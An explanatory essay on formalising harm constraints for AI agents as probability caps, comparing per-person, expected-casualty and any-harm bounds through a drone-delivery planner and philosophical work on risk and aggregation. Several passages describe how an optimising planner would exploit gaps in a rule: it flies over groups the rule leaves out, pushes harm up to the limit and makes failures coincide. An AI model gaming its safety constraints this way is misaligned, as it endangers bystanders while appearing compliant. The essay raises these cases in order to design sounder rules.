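# Bounding the risk of harm in a formal rule for AI agents: caps per person, caps on expected casualties, and chance constraints

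## Why a ban on harm needs probabilities

A harm constraint limits what an artificial agent may do to people, whatever its goals. The simplest is a ban on harming anyone. That works if the agent knows exactly what each of its acts will lead to, but an agent in the physical world has only estimates, so its designers have to rewrite the ban as a limit on probabilities. They can cap the risk to each person, the average number of people the agent harms, or the chance that harm exceeds some level. An agent that searches hard for the best plan the rule allows will exploit any gaps in the version they choose. The relevant theory comes partly from moral philosophers, who have debated risk and absolute prohibitions for decades, and partly from causal modelling and reinforcement learning (machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward).

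Suppose an AI agent plans routes for a fleet of delivery drones over a city of one million people. The fleet makes 500,000 flights a year, and each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of killing or seriously injuring someone on the ground. Better batteries and longer detours around busy streets would lower that chance, but no flight plan brings it to zero. Under the rule "never harm anyone", an agent that reads this as excluding every act that might harm someone cannot fly the drones at all. Even charging them in the warehouse would break the rule, because the batteries can catch fire. Under the rule "never do what is certain to harm someone", the agent can do almost anything, including flying a drone at head height through a street market in a gale, because the drone might not hit anyone.

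### Three ways to forbid a risk

The drones' problem is an example of a general problem with absolute prohibitions, which Huemer (2010) described for moral theories in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. An absolutist holds that some kinds of act are wrong however good the consequences. Suppose an act has probability *p* of being one of the forbidden kind. The absolutist can forbid it whenever *p* is above zero, only when *p* equals one, or whenever *p* exceeds some threshold *t* between zero and one.

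A ban on harm that forbids any risk at all is absurdly demanding. Nearly every contingent claim has some probability on a person's evidence, so nearly every act has some probability of being an act of nearly any kind, including a harmful one. Huemer uses the example of promises. Whatever someone does today might break a promise that she made years ago and has forgotten, so an absolutist about promises who tolerates no risk must conclude that everything she could do is wrong. For a machine, there is a further problem. If every option is forbidden, the rule gives the machine's planner no guidance, and the planner falls back on whatever its programmers wrote for that case.

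A rule that forbids only certain harm has the opposite fault. It is pointless because it almost never applies, since almost nothing an agent considers doing is certain to cause harm. Huemer illustrates both faults with criminal trials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that demands absolute certainty of guilt will never punish anyone, but one that accepts less will almost certainly punish some innocent people over enough trials, and the legislators who set it up know this.

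Forbidding only *intended* harm does not remove the need for probabilities. This restriction follows the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means or an end more severely than harm as a foreseen side effect. It is meant to avoid uncertainty because agents supposedly know their own intentions, but Huemer doubts that anyone knows them with certainty. He also points out that a rule against intentionally harming the innocent must still specify how probable it must be that the target is innocent. For the drone fleet, a ban on intended harm would not restrict how the drones fly, because the planner never aims at anybody.

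The remaining option is a threshold, which is the form that numerical caps take. It is flawed too, because acts that are each permissible can together carry an impermissible risk. With a limit of one in 100,000 per act, every flight in the example is permitted, since its risk is a tenth of the limit. Yet if the flights fail independently, the chance that the fleet hurts at least one person over the year is about 39%. A threshold is therefore incomplete until its author specifies which acts' risks are added together.

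Huemer's own remedy is to give up absolute weight. If certainly doing something wrong counts against an act with weight *W*, then doing it with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*. The risk from one drone flight then has a millionth of the weight of a certain serious injury, and the benefit of delivering a sufficiently useful parcel outweighs it.

### Tenenbaum's objection to multiplying

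Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks that this last step concedes too much. It assumes what he calls the multiplicative model, on which the rightness of an act depends on some function of probabilities multiplied by values. He counts duties that apply only above a threshold of confidence as instances of this model, whether the threshold varies with the seriousness of the duty or, as a trivial case, is fixed. His objection therefore applies to any cap on the probability of harm.

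Tenenbaum objects that multiplying by probability belongs to a different kind of ethics. Someone who wants to bring about as much of something as possible, like an investor comparing returns, has good reason to weight each outcome by its probability. A deontologist, who holds that certain acts are wrong in themselves, is not trying to maximize anything. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, for example, the theory doesn't settle whether a one-in-ten chance of saying something false expresses a tenth as much disrespect, and Tenenbaum sees no reason why the deontologist should have to say it does.

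In Tenenbaum's alternative, moral rules govern intentional acts, and risk affects which act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are three different kinds of act. One ought not to kill, one may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and one may impose trivial risks for small goods. A very significant good might justify a high-speed chase to catch a murderer, but not to catch a driver who owes someone an apology. An act of a more serious kind is not always more likely to kill. Tenenbaum imagines someone who is both a poor driver and a very bad shot. Giving a man a lift home might be more likely to kill him than shooting at him from ten metres, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him.

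Applied to the drones, this gives sensible verdicts without a calculation. An ordinary delivery imposes a trivial risk for a small good, while the low pass through the market endangers people for the sake of a parcel. But a route planner cannot apply the word "endanger" until somebody translates it into quantities the planner can compute, and those include probabilities. Tenenbaum disputes the claim that risk-weighted value *explains* why endangering people is wrong, but he does not deny that some mathematical function, perhaps a very unwieldy one, could reproduce the right verdicts. A machine's rule has to produce those verdicts but does not have to explain them.

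Part of the objection also applies to a numerical cap. Tenenbaum finds it plausible that a very small difference in risk cannot by itself turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. If it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire, aiming a millimetre further from the bystander does not make it right. Yet a cap permits a flight plan just under the limit and forbids a nearly identical one just over it. That may be acceptable for the sake of a rule that an auditor can check, but it means that the exact value of the cap has little moral authority and that a plan just below it deserves no special confidence.

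### What the rule has to define

The author of a probability cap must specify the event it covers. The **harm event** for person *i*, written *H*ᵢ, equals 1 if that person suffers the outcome that the rule forbids and 0 otherwise. In the drone example, the outcome is death or serious injury from one of the fleet's drones. The **individual risk** *p*ᵢ is the probability that *H*ᵢ equals 1. A yes-or-no event is easy to count but ignores differences in severity. A broken leg and a death both score 1, while a bruise and a year of bad sleep under a flight path both score 0.

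The rule must also list the people it covers, including residents, commuters, the technicians who handle the rotors, and customers who asked for a drone delivery. Leaving a group out matters more with an optimising agent than with a human dispatcher. If the rule covers only registered residents, flying over a camp of seasonal workers uses none of the fleet's allowance, and the planner will choose that route whenever it saves a minute.

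Risk depends on what the agent does across all the situations it may meet, so the rule should apply to the agent's **policy**, its full plan of what to do in each situation. For the fleet, this includes when to turn back in a rising wind, how much battery to hold in reserve and where to put down a drone that has lost a motor. Two policies can send the same drone along the same route on a calm day and differ tenfold in risk, because one brings a failing drone down in the river and the other sends it on towards the depot.

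Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually write the problem as a **constrained Markov decision process**. At each step the agent observes the current situation and chooses an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of what happens next. Each step brings a reward and may bring a cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. For the fleet, the reward could be one unit per parcel delivered and the cost one unit per person harmed, in which case the limit caps the average number of people harmed. The agent gets no reward for staying well below the limit, so if a riskier route delivers more parcels, the best policy will tend to bring the average harm close to whatever limit the rule's author set.

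The cost in such a model normally depends on what happened, such as a drone falling and hurting somebody. On most accounts, harm also depends on what *would* have happened otherwise. The rule therefore needs a **baseline**, a state or alternative act to compare with what happened when deciding whether a person was harmed.

### Harmed compared with what?

The baseline used to measure harm matters a great deal when people are already in danger. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) introduced a medical example in *Counterfactual harm* to show this, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) got different numbers for the same example in *Quantifying Harm*. The baseline hardly seems worth discussing when a drone strikes someone on her way to work, since she would have arrived unhurt without the drone.

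A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. One patient in five dies under either treatment, so we can't distinguish the treatments by counting deaths. Doctors still prefer Treatment 1, and both groups of researchers think the reason is how much harm each treatment does.

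| Option | Patients who die | Harmed, with no treatment as default | Harmed, with being cured as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Richens and colleagues build on the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an act harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. They compare each patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action, here no treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it was unaffected by it and would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment, so it harms 10% of patients.

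Beckers and colleagues change three things. They measure harm against a **default utility**, a level of well-being below which a person may count as harmed, and in this example they set it at being cured. They compare each option with every available alternative, not only with the default action as Richens and colleagues do. And they use a richer notion of causation, on which a treatment that kills a patient causes the death even if the disease would have killed him later. All the deaths under Treatment 2 therefore count as harm, which gives 20%. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have survived under Treatment 2 (assuming that the effects of the treatments are independent), which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The remaining 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. The paper gives no figure for leaving patients untreated, but by the same reasoning it is 46%, because half of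 them die and at least one of the treatments would have worked for 92% of those.

The two accounts agree that Treatment 1 does less harm than Treatment 2, but that isn't enough for a rule with a numerical limit. A cap of 12% on each patient's risk of harm permits both treatments on the first account and forbids both on the second. If the default is being cured, any cap below 16% rules out every option in the table, so the rule must also specify what the agent should do when no option complies.

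The last row of the table shows Beckers and colleagues' main objection to using "no treatment" as the default. Withholding treatment leaves every patient exactly as well off as the default does, so on this measure a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, even though half of its patients die. Anyone who minimised harm on this measure would choose no treatment over Treatment 2, which saves 30 more patients in every hundred.

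Richens and colleagues propose an agent that maximises expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ is its aversion to harm, rather than one that only minimises harm. If survival counts as 1, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the agent prefers Treatment 2 when λ is below 3. The objection is stronger against a fixed cap, because a cap below 10% rules out Treatment 2 however many lives it saves, while doing nothing complies with any cap.

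They also deny that the default has to be inaction. In their scheme the user states the default as part of the question, and it can be a clinical guideline. If the guideline calls for Treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the expected harm is above zero; if a passing stranger with no duty of care gives nothing, it is zero. This deals with the idle hospital, but the formula can now miss harm caused by the default action itself. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), a companion paper that treats harm as a yes-or-no matter, describes a doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing that drug was the default, it did no harm under the formula. Richens and colleagues would answer that someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should take no treatment as the default. That seems right for judging a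 single case afterward, but the author of a standing rule has to choose the default in advance. If the drone rule took the city's approved flight plan as its default, a crash on an approved route would not count as harm.

A default utility avoids that result, since falling below the default counts as harm even when the agent did what was expected. But someone has to choose the default, and the choice can reverse a recommendation. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would restore her to 1 but carries a small probability *p* of killing her. If the default is full health, the medication does harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery looks better. If she has grown used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the medication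 looks better. They regard this dependence on the default as a merit because it shows what people actually disagree about. For example, an American waiter counts a missing tip as a loss, while a European waiter may not. The dependence is also a reason for whoever writes a rule to specify the default before the agent starts planning.

Comparing an act with every alternative also means that whoever lists the alternatives partly decides whether the act counts as harmful. Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients only because Treatment 2 is on the list. Without Treatment 2, the figure would be zero, even though Treatment 1 would have the same effects. In an example from the companion paper, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision and injures its driver, Bob, who says he could have steered clear if the car had warned him. Beckers and colleagues distinguish harm from *strict*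 harm, which requires that the alternative would not have left the person even worse off. If the only options listed are "hit the fence" and "do nothing", the car harmed Bob but not strictly. If "warn Bob" is also listed, and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

The richer notion of causation is disputed. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river, watched by two enemy sharpshooters. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The definition that Beckers and colleagues use allows us to suppose that the officer had swum out, while holding fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The soldier would then have lived, so by this definition the officer harmed him, even though he was going to die either way. That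 verdict seems wrong. But holding facts fixed also lets the definition count it as harm when Treatment 2 kills patients whom the disease would have killed, and few people would want to give that up.

Whichever account of harm the author prefers, the agent needs a causal model as well as a record of outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only the situation, the action and the outcome will favour a needlessly harmful act after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the agent retrains. Their theorem covers objectives for single decisions, not a limit on injuries over 500,000 flights. But the same problem arises with such a limit, because a log of injuries does not record what would have happened to the same people if the agent had acted differently.

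For the drones, the simplest baseline is that the fleet does not fly. *H*ᵢ then equals 1 when a drone kills or seriously injures person *i* and she would have escaped that injury if the fleet had stayed on the ground. Delivery drones rarely protect passers-by, so the rival accounts will nearly always agree about them. The accounts disagree if the fleet starts carrying blood to hospitals. With grounding as the baseline, a patient who dies because the planner cancelled a flight does not count as harmed. An operator who wants that death to count must choose a different baseline or include the patient's survival in the reward.

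## The possible bounds compared on one example

With the grounded fleet as the baseline, *H*ᵢ has a definite value for every resident at the end of a year's flying. Adding these values up gives *N* = *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₙ, the number of people the fleet has harmed, where *n* is the number of people the rule covers. Before the year starts the planner has only probabilities, and a rule can limit them in three basic ways:

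- A **per-person cap** requires *p*ᵢ ≤ ε for every person *i*.
- A cap on **expected casualties** requires *E*[*N*] ≤ *c*. *E*[*N*] is the average number of people the fleet harms, also known as collective risk, and it equals *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ.
- An **any-harm bound** requires *P*(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ δ. It is the simplest **chance constraint**, a rule that the probability of some bad event may not exceed a limit. The bad event here is that the fleet harms at least one person.

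The limits ε and δ are probabilities, while *c* is a number of people and can be larger than one.

Aviation already uses measures similar to all three. *Third party risk modelling of Unmanned Aircraft System operations* (Blom, Jiang and colleagues) applies three indicators of risk to people on the ground to parcel-delivery drones: the expected number of ground fatalities per flight hour, individual risk, and societal risk. Societal risk concerns the probability of an accident with many victims. An any-harm bound is the extreme case of a limit on societal risk, because it counts accidents with even one victim.

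*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint. The limit on expected total cost, used above as the fleet's casualty cap, is among the most popular, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. The survey's version includes a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. At a discount of 1% per step, an injury at the 500th step counts for less than a hundredth of an injury at the start, so a cap on casualties should leave the discount out. The survey also covers the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state. None of the seven formulations tracks harm to each person separately, so a designer who wants a per-person cap has to add one cost function per person or per group.

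### How the three quantities are related

For any policy,

max *p*ᵢ ≤ *P*(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ *E*[*N*] ≤ *n* × max *p*ᵢ.

The proof starts with the person at greatest risk. Whenever the fleet harms her, it has harmed at least one person, so *P*(*N* ≥ 1) can't be lower than her individual risk.

The middle inequality is the **union bound**, or Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ, which equals *E*[*N*] because the average of *H*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ and averages add whether or not the events are independent. The two sides differ when accidents have several victims. A crash that injures 40 people adds 40 to *N* but is only one occasion when somebody got hurt.

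The last inequality holds because *E*[*N*] is a sum of *n* terms, none of which is larger than max *p*ᵢ.

In their survey, Wachi and colleagues give the same proof of the union bound for unsafe time steps instead of people. Joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so designers sometimes limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which guarantees that the chance constraint holds. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation because it also forbids some policies that satisfy the chance constraint. If the designer counts injured people instead of unsafe steps, these additional forbidden policies are ones that can injure several people at once, and the designer may want to forbid them anyway.

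If all three limits were the same number, any policy that met the cap on expected casualties would also meet the other two. In practice the limits differ, because a tolerable risk for one person is far smaller than a tolerable total for a city, and so the bounds forbid different things. For the drones, let ε be one in a million per year. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives this figure as the Dutch limit for homes and schools near hazardous industrial sites, and estimates that a lifetime at that risk shortens life expectancy by about a day. Let *c* be 0.01, or one casualty per century on average, and let δ be 0.01, or one year in a hundred in which the fleet hurts anybody.

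With these numbers, the per-person cap alone guarantees only that *E*[*N*] is at most 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 1, which is a hundred times *c*. The any-harm bound adds nothing to a rule that already has the casualty cap, because the probability of any harm is at most *E*[*N*] by the union bound, the cap keeps *E*[*N*] at or below *c*, and *c* equals δ. The any-harm bound matters if the rule has no casualty cap, or if its author sets δ below *c*.

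### Five flight plans

Suppose the planner can choose among five plans for the year. The plans are deliberately extreme, and no parcel drone could kill a whole city, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The same patterns appear when a hundred drones fall on a crowd.

| Plan | Who is at risk | Largest *p*ᵢ (limit 10⁻⁶) | *E*[*N*] (limit 0.01) | *P*(*N* ≥ 1) (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
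| A | A million people, independently, at 10⁻⁶ each | 10⁻⁶: passes | 1: **fails** | about 0.63: **fails** |
| B | One person, at 0.01 | 0.01: **fails** | 0.01: passes | 0.01: passes |
| C | A million people, through one fault of probability 10⁻⁶ that kills them all | 10⁻⁶: passes | 1: **fails** | 10⁻⁶: passes |
| D | 10,000 people, independently, at 10⁻⁶ each | 10⁻⁶: passes | 0.01: passes | about 0.00995: passes |
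| E | A million people, through one fault of probability 10⁻⁸ that kills them all | 10⁻⁸: passes | 0.01: passes | 10⁻⁸: passes |

If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody is hurt is the product of each person's chance of not being hurt. Under plan A, that is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power of one million, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one casualty is about 0.63. For the 10,000 people in plan D, the chance of at least one casualty is 0.00995, slightly below the expected number of casualties, 0.01, because two or more people might be hurt in the same year.

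The per-person cap rules out only plan B, the casualty cap rules out plans A and C, and the any-harm bound rules out only plan A. Plans D and E satisfy all three.

### The same risk to each person, in separate accidents or one

Plan A is a case of **dilution**, in which each person's risk stays within the cap but the expected total grows with the number of people exposed. The fleet as first described is a half-size version of plan A. If the risk from its 500,000 flights is spread evenly over the city and each accident hurts one person, each resident's risk is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the per-person cap. The expected number of people hurt is 0.5, which is 50 times *c*, and the 39% chance of hurting somebody is 39 times δ. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 10⁻⁵ probability per year of causing a death through technical failure. A thousand such cars cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and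 ten million cause an average of 100.

A plan like this is hard to judge by imagining it. Beckers and colleagues discuss two scenarios from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. In one, they drive out to buy headache medicine. In the other, poisonous gas threatens their city. Norcross claims that people regard the gas as worse than one premature death, one death as worse than five million moderate headaches, and the headaches as worse than the driving. Beckers and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction to familiarity. They say people treat the risk of an everyday drive as zero and exaggerate the risk of a frightening new hazard. Yet both scenarios have five expected deaths and, if the risks are independent, a chance above 99% of at least one. An author who chose the drones' limits by intuition might therefore choose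 stricter ones in the fleet's first year than in its tenth.

Plan C gives every resident the same risk as plan A and has the same expected number of casualties. But its harms are **correlated**, so the fleet harms either everyone or no one. Measured by the chance of hurting anybody, C looks about 630,000 times safer than A. An optimising planner whose only limit is the any-harm bound therefore has a reason to make failures coincide, for example by putting every drone on a single control link so that they all keep flying or all come down.

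Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, study what a planner can conclude from individual risks alone. They start from a 1980 model by Ralph Keeney in which each person independently lives or dies with a known probability. They drop the assumption of independence because planners often cannot estimate how losses depend on each other. In an earthquake, for example, the dependence comes from the epicentre, the soil and the alignment of the buildings. If all we know about the drones is that each of a million residents runs a risk of 10⁻⁶, then *P*(*N* ≥ 1) could be as low as 10⁻⁶, as in plan C, or as high as 1, if the fleet were certain to hit exactly one resident chosen at random. An auditor can check the per-person cap and the casualty cap from the list of individual risks, but to check the any-harm bound she also needs a model of how failures combine, unless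 the expected total is already below δ, in which case the union bound guarantees that *P*(*N* ≥ 1) is too.

A TU Delft textbook compares a system that has a 0.01 chance per year of killing one person with a system that has a 0.0001 chance per year of killing 100. Both average 0.01 deaths a year, and the example is meant to show that the rarer, larger accident has a higher standard deviation (a measure of how widely outcomes vary around their average). But the textbook gives almost equal values, 0.0995 and 0.1000, because it uses the formula for 100 people who die independently. If they all die together, as the example says, the second system's standard deviation is about 1, ten times that of the first.

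Physicists have defended a real experiment with figures similar to plan C's. To show that a heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States was safe, one group calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". If the drone limits covered the same ten years, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would easily meet the per-person cap and the any-harm bound, but the expected deaths would be 12,000 times the casualty cap. Kent stresses that 2 × 10⁻⁸ was only an upper bound and that the true risk may have been zero.

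### The same total, on one person or on ten thousand

Plans B and D both have an expected total of 0.01, but in plan B all of it falls on one person, perhaps a night watchman whose hut lies under the approach to the depot. Neither the casualty cap nor the any-harm bound prevents this **concentration** of risk. A 1% chance of death or serious injury each year is very high for someone who did not choose it. TU Delft gives about the same annual risk of death for mountain climbers.

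*On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari and colleagues, 2021) isolates this difference by writing each policy as a list of each person's probability of harm. With one unit of harm to allocate among 100 people, a policymaker could give it all to one person and guarantee the safety of the other 99, or could spread the risk. The total harm is the same, but people see the two policies as quite different. Military drafts involve the same choice, since the army needs the same number of recruits however it picks them. One draft system called up 20-year-olds first and used a lottery of birthdays to set the order within each age group. Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people find it especially troubling to put all the risk on one person.

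Moving from B to D makes the plan fairer but its outcome harder to predict. Blanchet and colleagues prove that when the planner does not know how the deaths depend on each other, sharing a fixed total of individual risk more equally always enlarges the set of possible distributions for the number of deaths. Plan B has only one possible distribution, a 1% chance of one victim. If the planner wrongly assumes that the 10,000 risks in plan D are independent, D could have that distribution too, or it could carry a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 victims at once, which all three bounds would still permit.

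### The plans that pass everything

Plan D looks like the best of the five if its risks are independent, but it covers only 10,000 people. Using it in each of a hundred districts would add up to plan A. If a separate copy of the planner runs each district and the rule applies to each copy separately, every copy complies, but the city faces one expected casualty a year and a 63% chance of at least one. The weakness lies in the rule's **accounting window**, the acts, time span and agent copies over which it adds up risk.

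Plan E is the same as plan C except that the fault is a hundred times rarer. If the fault occurs, it still harms the whole city. Compared with plan D, plan E has the same expected casualties, a hundredth of the individual risk, and about a millionth of the chance of hurting anybody. E is therefore no worse than D on any of the three measures.

Kent would not consider that ranking cautious enough, though someone who cares only about the average number of casualties would accept it. He argues from standard principles of risk aversion that a small chance of killing a great many people is at least as bad as the certainty of the expected number of deaths. TU Delft also notes that people may judge the loss of 1,000 lives in one explosion differently from 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents.

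Lowering the limits would not solve the problem. Halving *c* would forbid plan E, but it would also forbid plan D, and it would still allow a version of E with a fault of probability 10⁻⁹. For any positive ε, *c* and δ, a sufficiently rare fault satisfies all three bounds no matter how many people it would kill, so a rule meant to stop plan E needs a separate limit on very large accidents.

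## What ethical theories say the rule should limit

We can calculate which bounds each of the five flight plans satisfies, but which bound the rule should use is a moral question. The answer depends on what makes it wrong to put someone at risk. Philosophers have mostly debated this using cases like plan A, which spreads a tiny risk over the whole city, and plan B, which puts a large risk on a single night watchman.

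### Risks that each person could accept

The moral case for a per-person cap comes mainly from contractualism, the theory that people should act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, counts only individuals' objections and weighs them against each other in pairs. The number of people who share an objection makes no difference, as Fried explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, so a million mild complaints never add up to one grave complaint.

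When the outcome is uncertain, a contractualist has to decide what people know when they raise their objections. On the **ex ante** view, each person judges an act by her own prospects before anyone knows how it will turn out. Johann Frick defended this view in a 2015 article, "Contractualism and Social Risk", and Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, retells its standard example. A government can vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, and the vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. On average it will kill 100 children. Yet if the disease is bad enough, each child's prospects are better with the vaccine than without it, so no child has grounds to object in advance. A per-person cap of one in a million permits the programme, but an any-harm bound forbids it, as does any cap on expected casualties below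 100.

The example suits the cap because each child gets both the risk and the benefit. A man who walks to work under a flight path and never orders a parcel gets only the risk. His objection has to be weighed against a customer's objection to waiting longer for her delivery, so how much risk he must accept depends on what the delivery is worth to her. Ex ante contractualism therefore supports limiting each person's risk, but gives no reason to use the same ε for every kind of delivery, since one in a million might be too high for pizza and too low for blood.

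Fried, a legal scholar, thinks the ex ante view brings back the adding up of benefits and harms across people that contractualists wanted to avoid, because people who know only their prospects will each choose the principle with the best expected result for themselves. When benefits and risks fall evenly on everyone, this is roughly the principle that produces the greatest total well-being.

Suppose each of the *n* residents gains a benefit *b* from the drone deliveries and faces a probability *p* of an injury with harm *h*. Each resident accepts the fleet if *b* > *ph*. Multiplying both sides by *n* gives *nb* > *nph*, and *np* is the expected number of casualties, so the residents accept the fleet exactly when its total benefit exceeds its expected total harm. Under plan A, anyone for whom a year of deliveries outweighs a one-in-a-million risk of injury will accept. If all the residents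 accept, the city accepts an average of one casualty a year.

Fried allows exceptions where people know in advance that the risk falls unevenly. She thinks that with bodily harm we usually lack this information or cannot act on it systematically. The fleet's planner has it, since it must estimate every *p*ᵢ to comply with a per-person cap. The watchman in plan B can object to his 1% risk however many customers gain from it, so the cap protects him in a way that a comparison of totals would not.

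### Judging by who ends up harmed

The rival **ex post** view judges an act by how people actually fare. According to Fried, Scanlon held this view. In a 1982 essay, he argues that the "Losers", those who fare worst under a principle, may still have reasonable grounds to reject it even if a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose it. Some readers see a shift towards the ex ante view in his 1998 book, but Fried does not.

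Taken strictly, the ex post view forbids far too much. Fried imagines that each person knows in advance what will happen to her. Someone who knows she will die so that others can have a new bridge will reject any principle that allows the bridge, and almost every principle that permits some risk of grave harm would be rejected by someone in her position. The drones would then again be forbidden to impose any risk at all, a rule Huemer found absurdly demanding.

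Many ex post theorists therefore give objections less weight the less likely it is that *anyone* will suffer grave harm. As Francis describes their position, we should act as though we knew who would suffer the harm if it is certain that somebody will, but every objection is weak if it is unlikely that anybody will. This amounts to an any-harm bound, which counts against plan A but permits plan C, even though plan C's one rare fault would kill the whole city. Michael Otsuka's version may differ, since he writes that what matters is the expected number of people who suffer the harm, which would favour a casualty cap.

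Four imaginary choices from Francis separate the two views:

| The choice | Ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|
| Save Ted, or save 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million | Ted | The 800 |
| Save 100 people from certain death, or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million die | The 100 | The 100, on most versions |
| Spare Ted a 99% risk of death, or spare 99 million people a broken finger each | Ted | Ted |
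| Stop a lottery that gives 99 million people a one-in-100-million risk of death each, or spare 99 million others a broken finger each | Spare the fingers | Stop the lottery |

The first choice counts against the ex ante view. Each of the eight million has a one-in-10,000 risk of death, which is too weak a claim to compete with Ted's certain death, so the ex ante theorist saves Ted and lets 800 people die. Frick answered that fairness to individuals is only one part of morality, and that concern for people's well-being can outweigh it and justify saving the 800. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks this answer fails. If total well-being can outweigh fairness, he argues, then curing enough headaches can outweigh saving a life, which is the conclusion the theory was meant to avoid.

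The last two choices count against the ex post view. In both, the chance that somebody dies is 99%, so an ex post theorist has to treat them alike. Francis changes the lottery so that only one man, Bill, has to enter, with one ticket. His risk is about a tenth of the risk of a fatal injury on an American car journey, and we need not let 99 million people break their fingers to spare him that. Suppose the other players enter too. Bill's risk doesn't change, and neither does the strength of his objection if we judge each person's objection separately. The same is true of every other player, so we still need not let the 99 million break their fingers. To reach the opposite verdict, the ex post theorist has to combine the players' objections into a strong one that no single player has.

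Otsuka replies that any victim will be a real person, not a statistical fiction. If that person is Bill, he should have the same strong claim when he enters alone with the same ticket. Francis answers that nobody can know beforehand whether Bill's number will come up, so a theory that gives him a strong claim only if it will come up cannot guide anyone's decision.

Bastian Steuwer proposed another way to identify who has the strong objection, by describing people in terms of how they fare: "the person who loses most", "the person who loses second-most" and so on. A per-person cap can also pick people out either by name or by how they fare. Under plan A, every resident picked out by name has a risk of 10⁻⁶, but "the unluckiest resident" has a risk of 63%, because the fleet harms her whenever it harms anybody. A per-person cap that applies to people described in this way therefore becomes an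 any-harm bound. Francis would exclude such descriptions by requiring that the risk we assign to a person match her own assessment of it. He defends this only for cases in which the agent and the people at risk have the same information, so his defense doesn't cover a planner that monitors every drone's battery and knows more than the pedestrians below.

### Tiny risks, repeated

In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) derives the same conflict from two ordinary convictions, without any theory about objections. One is that it is wrong to cure many people's headaches instead of saving someone else's life. The other is that it is permissible to expose a person to a negligible risk of death to give her a small benefit, such as driving her to the airport so she doesn't have to take the subway.

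He imagines someone who has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to save her but leaves her with a headache. A second antidote cures the headache as well, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, in which case she dies. By the second conviction, a doctor may give her the second antidote. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the doctor may do this once, she may do it for any series of patients, since each patient's risk is the same as if she were the only one.
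2. Over a long enough series, it is nearly certain that about one patient in every billion will die and the rest will lose their headaches.
3. So the doctor may make this pattern of deaths and cures nearly certain.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a pattern, it is also wrong to make it nearly certain.
5. So the doctor may bring the pattern about, which means curing 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving a life.

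The first conviction rules that out. Norcross's argument about headaches and drives to the pharmacy has a similar structure, but it depends on ranking outcomes as better or worse, which many opponents of adding-up refuse to do. Dougherty's argument relies only on claims about what a person is permitted to do.

The step from one patient to a series is the easiest to doubt. Derek Parfit held that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it may affect a very large number of people or when we take it a very large number of times. Dougherty thinks this is mistaken for independent risks. For example, whether someone should go home on Tuesday to check that the gas is off does not depend on whether she went back last week. He agrees that some risks build on each other. If every extra child in a lifeboat doubles its chance of sinking, the number already aboard affects whether another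 may get in, but he says that even then the risk to each child is what matters.

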